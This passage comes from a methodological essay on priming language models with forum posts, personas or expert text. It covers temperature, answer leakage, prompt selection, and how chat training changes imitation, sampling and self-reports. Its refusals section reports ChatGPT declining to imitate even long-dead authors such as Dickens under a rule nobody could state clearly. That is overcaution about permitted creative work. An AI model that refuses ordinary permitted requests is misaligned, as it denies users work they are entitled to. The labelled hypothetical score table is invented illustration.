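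This is likely because current models already answer factual questions about as well as they can without a persona. An expert persona can therefore improve their answers only a little, while a toddler persona can make them much worse. These studies didn't test text written by experts, but Cheng and colleagues' finding that worked examples rarely help strong models suggests that such text would also help little.

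### Models that outplay the players they learned from

Imitation doesn't always limit a model to the level of the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on records of human chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. Unlike the models Slatton and Carlini prompted, these had never been trained on games by stronger players. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500.

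They did so only at a low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In its usual form, temperature τ changes the probability of an answer y like this:

> P_τ(y) = P(y)^(1/τ) / Σ P(y′)^(1/τ)

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. Suppose a model has learned that 60% of forum users give the right answer, $27, and 40% answer $26. At τ = 1 it answers correctly 60% of the time, as the users do. This rises to 69% at τ = 0.5, 88% at τ = 0.2, and nearly 100% when τ is close to zero.

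Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model sampled at τ = 1 can't beat the best player it learned from, because its play is an average of all the players. At low temperature, the model picks the most common move, as in a majority vote. If weak players make different blunders in the same position, that move is often a good one. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions.

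The vote fails when people share a mistake. If 60% of the forum answered $26, a low temperature would make the model wrong nearly every time. Voting also helps little when the players already agree. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too alike. Moves in common positions did vary less in that set, but the researchers couldn't measure this for the many positions that occur only once. They claim that the method removes errors, not that it produces new reasoning.

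These models had no priming text, but the result matters for priming. Milička and colleagues argue that a model told to simulate a human expert won't perform better than humans, because it will simulate human imperfections too. Low-temperature sampling can remove some of those imperfections, so a model that had learned the forum's answers perfectly could still score far above the average user. But when a general-purpose model does better than the writers of its priming text, the simpler explanation is that it also learned from better writers.

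### What a primed score can prove

The earlier account of inference, in which an answer's probability is a weighted average over possible sources, leads to two rules. For a benchmark score, the average becomes:

> score = r × Σₛ wₛ × aₛ

Here r is the share of responses that the scoring program can read. The weight wₛ is the probability that the model continues the text as source s would, and aₛ is its accuracy when it does. The weights add up to 1, so the score can't be higher than the largest aₛ. (Low temperature can push it higher, as in chess, but the extra correct answers still come from the model.)

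A score of 80% means that the model can get about 80% right in at least one way of writing, provided the priming text didn't supply the answers or the method. A low score could mean that the responses were unreadable, that the model was imitating weak writers, or that it is inaccurate whichever writers it imitates. Only the last is inability, so a low score is good evidence of inability only if other prompts and fine-tuning don't raise it.

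In a hypothetical experiment with invented scores, a researcher gives five models 200 new discount problems, first with no priming text and then after each of three kinds of text. Novices (the forum users) wrote the first kind. The other two are by experts, with mathematics teachers writing about their work in one and surgeons writing about theirs in the other. None of the texts contains a solved discount problem.

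| | No text | Novices | Teachers | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 55% | 81% | 79% |
| Model B | 60% | 59% | 80% | 61% |
| Model C | 60% | 62% | 79% | 80% |
| Model D | 60% | 80% | 81% | 79% |
| Model E | 20% | 19% | 22% | 21% |

With 200 problems per prompt, differences of less than about 9 points could easily be chance.

Model A can solve about 80% of the problems, so the 55% it scored after the forum posts isn't its limit. The surgeons' text didn't lower the score, so added text alone doesn't explain the drop. The posts may have made the model imitate careless students, or made its answers so short that it skipped the working. The researcher would have to read the responses to find out.

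Only the teachers' text helped Model B. If that text didn't explain how to solve the problems, the improvement shows that the model already had the ability. But if one teacher mentioned that pupils forget to take the second discount off the reduced price, the model may have learned the method from the text. The researcher should remove any such remarks and run the test again.

Model C gives better evidence of existing ability, because surgeons' notes couldn't have taught it about discounts. Something both groups of experts share, perhaps careful prose, seems to have brought out the ability. Model D also has the ability, but the novices' text worked as well as the experts', so the improvement didn't depend on the writers' skill.

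Model E has shown little ability under any prompt. Before concluding that it can't solve the problems, the researcher should at least ask it to work step by step and try fine-tuning it on a few worked examples. If fine-tuning works only after thousands of examples, it may have taught the model something new.

### Leakage from the priming text

The first rule fails if the prompt includes the answer, as some do by design. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model a question, the correct answer and a student's ability level, then asks for that student's response. This can be reasonable for simulating students, since knowing the right answer may help a model produce a plausible wrong one. But a correct response is then not evidence that the model could have solved the question itself.

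Accidental leaks are harder to find. A forum thread might contain the shirt question with the same prices, or a worked answer to a similar one. Searching the priming text for the answer catches only the question with the same prices. A better check is to change the numbers in the question. If the shirt costs $80, the right answer is $54, and a model that still writes $27 is copying.

Changing the numbers won't show whether the model learned the method from the prompt, because a model that did will also get $54. The researcher has to remove every passage that explains how successive discounts work, or compare real discounts with an invented rule, as described earlier.

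### Choosing among prompts and reporting the choice

A researcher who tries many priming texts can find a large effect where none exists. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% whatever text comes first, and the researcher tests 20 texts on separate sets of 100 questions. By chance, the best score will average about 69% and the worst about 51%. If the researcher reports only those two scores, good text will appear to raise ability by 18 points.

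If the difference was luck, it should disappear in a second test on new questions. Using several texts from each population also helps. Milička and colleagues used ten transcripts for each age, and Salewski and colleagues repeated their Vicuna tests with six wordings of the persona prompt.

A report on primed scores should include the full priming text, who wrote it and how the researcher selected it. It should also give the number of texts tried, including those that had no effect, and the scores with no text and with unrelated text. Readers also need the exact model version, the temperature, the limit on response length and the scoring rule, with separate counts of wrong answers, missing answers and refusals. Without the missing-answer counts that Doudkin published, readers could not tell how much of the apparent drunkenness came from responses that lacked an answer letter.

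## Whether chat training changes what priming can show

A base model given three forum posts and the shirt question writes more of the forum page, while a chat model answers the person who pasted them in. If the posts have little effect on a chat model's answer, they may contain little information, or chat training may have changed what the model does with them.

### From continuing a page to answering a user

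A base model might continue a forum page with a reply such as "27 i think", but it could also write a new question or a moderator's warning, because forum pages contain all of these. The researcher has to lay out the prompt so that a reply to the question is the most likely continuation.

Chat training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers often follow this with preference optimisation, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers, and sometimes with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems. The conversations follow a fixed template that marks where each turn begins and ends.

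When a researcher sends the forum posts to a chat model, the template puts them in the user's turn, and the model writes the assistant's turn that follows. On the inference account, the posts are now evidence about the user, but the assistant gives the answer. The model may still continue in the forum's voice ("27 bucks lol"), describe the posts ("These look like posts from a student forum"), or ignore them and answer as it would have without them.

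Instructing a chat-trained model to write the next post can give it a task similar to the base model's. But its output then also depends on how it follows that instruction, which complicates any comparison with a base model that didn't need one.

### Continuing human texts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words of human text from genres including news, fiction, academic writing and speech. Each model wrote 500 more words in the same style. The researchers compared these with the next 500 words of the original by counting 66 features from a list by linguist Douglas Biber, such as hedges, passives and nouns made from verbs.

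GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns like "development" at 2.1 times. The Llama 3 base models stayed much closer to the human rates than their chat versions did, and the larger Llama models were no closer than the smaller ones. The chat versions sometimes wrote "Here is the continuation of the text", which raised the smaller one's use of the word "continuation" to 52 times the human rate.

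The researchers dropped every text for which any model refused or gave an unusable answer, leaving 8,290 of 12,000. The results may therefore miss the subjects that some models handle worst. They also had no base version of GPT-4o, so only the Llama pairs show what chat training changed.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used a similar design with sixteen models and combined Biber's features into six dimensions. One dimension runs from conversational to densely informative text. Another runs from references that depend on the situation, such as "here", to explicit ones.

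An author's style also drifts within a text, so they scaled each model's error by the variation between two passages of the same human text:

> b = mean(v₂ − v_model) / SE(v₂ − v₁)

Here v is a text's position on one dimension, with v₁ for the first human passage, which the model receives, and v₂ for the author's own continuation. SE is the standard error of the average difference between the two human passages. The overall score, B, is the square root of the sum of the six squared b values, and a lower score means a closer match.

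In an invented example with 100 texts and two dimensions, the difference between an author's two passages has a standard deviation of 5 points on the first dimension and 1 point on the second. Dividing by √100 gives standard errors of 0.5 and 0.1. A model that misses by 4 points on the first dimension and 1.2 on the second gets scores of 4/0.5 = 8 and 1.2/0.1 = 12. The smaller miss gets the higher score because the differences between passages vary less on the second dimension. The combined score is √(8² + 12²), or about 14.4.

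The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so with 400 texts and the same misses, both scores would double. The benchmark can rank models on one set of texts, but scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable. Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the average, so a model could score well while getting most individual texts wrong.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts overall. An old OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did very well on the explicit-reference dimension, where most other models failed. Milička and colleagues also compared the chat and completion versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the first two dimensions, the versions differed mainly in fiction and little in press and academic texts.

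The base models continued the text. The chat models tended to treat it as a task, answering questions in it, summarising it or rating it, so they needed an instruction to continue in the same style. The base and chat models therefore differed in both training and prompt. The prompt alone can change a model's style a lot. With ChatGPT's long default instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with the short instruction.

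### Whether the difference holds up

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and chat models from the same family the same human-written openings and matched output length. The chat models' continuations had less word-for-word overlap with a large collection of human text than the base models' did. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), chat versions wrote less emotionally charged stories than base versions in all nine comparisons across model families and types of fiction.

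Chat training also makes a model's output less varied. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that base models continued Reddit dialogues in more varied ways than their chat versions, in both wording and meaning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found the same for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A chat model asked to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, still produced much less varied stories than the base model.

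One study, *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), concluded instead that chat training doesn't increase stylistic divergence. It compared four pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But its measure of divergence rose in three of the four pairs, in one of them from 8 to 105. Since the test couldn't distinguish even that rise from chance, it was too noisy to show that chat training had no effect.

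*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) may have the most useful result for priming. It found that chat training made models worse at adjusting to examples that show a particular pattern of outputs, but didn't reduce the benefit of examples that draw out a general ability. So a chat model could be a fair test of the elicitation view but a poor test of whether posts make a model answer like their writers.

### Two hundred answers or one estimate

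Researchers who count primed answers usually assume that each is a separate draw from the distribution of answers the model predicts. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this assumption in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 trials.

The researchers scored the results by total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues used for opinion surveys. The distance here is 0.30 because 30% of the answers would have to change to match the target. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for the whole distribution in a single request, it gave 70% and 30%, which matches the target, so the distance was zero.

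Across five such targets, the average distance was 0.52 for repeated answers and 0.03 for descriptions. The comparison favors descriptions, because the prompt stated the target and a description only had to repeat it. Still, the repeated answers varied very little, and adding examples to the prompt only reduced their average distance to 0.50. A higher temperature can't fix this either. For some targets, the top answer was more than a million times as probable as the next, so recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

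The table gives the average distance for three open models before and after chat training. Lower is better.

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either. Each missed two of the five targets by more than 0.20, and on the 70/30 split Llama's chat version did better than its base version. But on average, the chat versions did worse than the base versions in all three families. In OLMo 2, an open model with published checkpoints, the distance grew at every stage of chat training, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. Further training without instructions didn't have this effect, as a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code had a distance of 0.17.

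Jang and colleagues then ran a harder test, on 100 questions from US opinion surveys, where the prompt didn't contain the real distribution of answers. One method asked GPT-4o each question as 100 different demographic personas and counted the answers, as in a silicon sample. The other asked GPT-4o once, without personas, what share of the public would choose each option. The distance from the real survey was 0.46 for the persona count and 0.22 for the single estimate. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the questions from one persona to the next lowered the persona count's distance to 0.36.

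In a smaller set of repeated runs, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times. Suchecki and Florès found similarly little variation within personas.

Counting a chat model's answers can exaggerate a small priming effect or hide a large one. Suppose a model estimates that 55% of forum users want calculators in every exam, and priming it with their posts lowers the estimate to 45%. If it always gives the answer it considers more likely, 200 runs would go from all yes to all no. If the posts lowered its estimate from 90% to 60%, all 200 answers would stay yes. The usual standard error would be zero in both cases because the model repeats the same answer, not because the count measures the effect precisely.

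The researcher can use different posts in each run, so that at least the prompts vary. It also helps to ask the model, after the same posts, what share of the forum's users would give each answer. This measures what the model expects of the forum. It doesn't show how the model would write as a member or what it can do, so a study of style or ability still needs the counted answers. Even for opinions, a distance of 0.22 is a large error.

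### What a model represents and what it reports

A researcher might instead ask the chat model whether its primed answer sounds like the forum, but *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives reasons to distrust the reply.

Students wrote short chat messages in German, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages on the same topics. For some of the AI messages, the prompt included a student's other messages as a style guide, which is corpus priming with one writer. The students' feedback then guided a revision. Six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged from the first 25 words of each message whether a person or an AI had written it.

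The messages contained enough information to distinguish AI writing from human writing. Human judges ranked an AI message as more AI-like than a human-written one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did so 89% of the time. Laubrock also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal states instead of its answers, and they typically reached 83%. The table shows how well the models' own answers ranked the messages, with the same plain prompt before and after chat training. I converted the percentages in the table and for both kinds of classifier from Laubrock's sensitivity scores.

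| Model | Base | After chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 28% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48% | 58% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 44% | 31% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49% | 49% |

A model that scores 28% is detecting real differences but attributing them to the wrong source. Most of the chat models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, though the AI messages in this set used more verbs than the human ones. For these messages alone, the average fall in sensitivity after chat training could be due to chance. Averaged over the messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, sensitivity fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two.

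To find out what had changed, Laubrock swapped internal states between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models. At the middle layer, swapping the states for the message changed almost nothing, but swapping those for the question and answer cue after it transferred much or all of the difference between the versions. By that depth, the versions differed mostly in how they used the message when processing the question. In one of the models, the states for the message also mattered in the lower layers.

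Sixteen labelled examples improved most models' judgements, but where Laubrock compared a chat model with its base version, the chat model still did worse. Chat training doesn't always make reports worse, though. On negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models didn't use that information in their answers, and chat training corrected this.

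The chat models also reacted strongly to explicit statements. Changing the stated share of AI-written messages in a prompt from 20% to 80% should raise the odds of "AI" by a factor of 16. The base models raised them by a factor of 1.2 to 4, and five of the six chat models raised them by a factor of at least 39, although the effect varied with the wording. A label like "these are posts by fifteen-year-olds" might therefore sway a chat model more than the posts do, so a study should test the posts with and without the label.

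Laubrock's study shows that a model's report can omit or contradict what its internal states contain. A primed chat model's report that it noticed nothing unusual about the posts is therefore weak evidence that they had no effect. A separate classifier is a better way to measure whether the answer sounds like the forum. Laubrock tested judgements about text, not imitation, so the study doesn't show that a chat model has learned a forum's opinions and fails to express them.

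### Refusals to imitate

A company can also decide that its model shouldn't imitate someone. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), an audit published on 15 July 2026 found that ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July, Ars Technica found that it also refused to imitate Ernest Hemingway and Charles Dickens. Instead, it offered to write something original with an author's general qualities.

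The exact rule for when ChatGPT refuses to imitate an author's style is unclear. In *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles*, Moon (2026) reported that ChatGPT refused to imitate Agatha Christie closely, and its stated reason was that her works are still under copyright. Copyright can't explain the refusal for Dickens, who died in 1870. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026) found that ChatGPT still imitated Shakespeare and Marlowe. OpenAI's published model specification, dated December, had no rule on imitating an author's prose.

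In the July audit, Gemini imitated living authors without objection, Claude and Copilot did so with caveats, and Perplexity refused. These differences come from policy, so they are weak evidence of which model can imitate best.

There seem to be no reports of a reversal by early October 2026. But the July reports concern requests that name a famous author, so it is unclear what happens when a user pastes in someone's text without a name. A pasted chapter by Stephen King might trigger the refusals, but anonymous forum posts probably don't. Copying the user's own style is clearly allowed. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Teaches ChatGPT To Write Like You* (2026) describes a feature OpenAI launched in September that learns a person's favourite phrases, sign-offs and capitalisation from their emails and messages.

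A researcher can check this by running a few trial prompts with and without the writer's name. A deliberately loose imitation is harder to spot than an outright refusal, and a study that missed it would underestimate how well the model can imitate. Anyone who now repeats Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparison of famous authors with ChatGPT could run into this problem.

### Which model to test

The chat model is the one to test for how an assistant behaves when users paste in forum posts, because it is the model they use. It is also a reasonable place to start when testing for an ability. If it fails, the base model is worth trying before concluding that the ability is missing.

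For a silicon sample or a study of style, I would start with a base model, since it continues text by default and its output varies more. That output also needs checking, because one Llama base model that Reinhart and colleagues tested repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times in a single text.

A claim that chat training caused a difference requires testing the model both before and after that training. Laubrock's comparison is a good pattern to follow. Both models get the same plain prompt, and the chat model separately gets the same question in its own template. If the answers change only with the template, the prompt's format matters, and the change in the weights can't be the whole explanation.

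Outsiders can't run a base version of GPT-4o or of most leading closed models released since. If such a model doesn't sound like the forum, the researcher can't tell whether it never learned how the forum's users write or learned it but chat training suppresses it. Comparing the base and chat versions of an open model can suggest which way chat training shifts the writing, but the pairs that Jang and colleagues compared had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may differ.

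A completion version isn't always a substitute for a base model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's completion version was also trained on human preferences, and in Milička and colleagues' English test it did very well at a temperature of 1 but came second to last at 0. Recent base models may also have learned from web pages full of chatbot text, which is why the researchers valued davinci-002, a model from before such pages were common.

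Researchers working in a language other than English may have no usable base model. Milička and colleagues found none for Czech, where both davinci-002 and Llama 3.1 failed to produce usable text. The best Czech score, close to 40, came from a chat model, Claude 3 Opus. It was about as bad as the worst English scores, though the number of texts could explain some of the difference between the languages. Someone studying a Czech homework forum would therefore have to use a chat model, and could report what it did with the posts but not how much of that was due to chat training.
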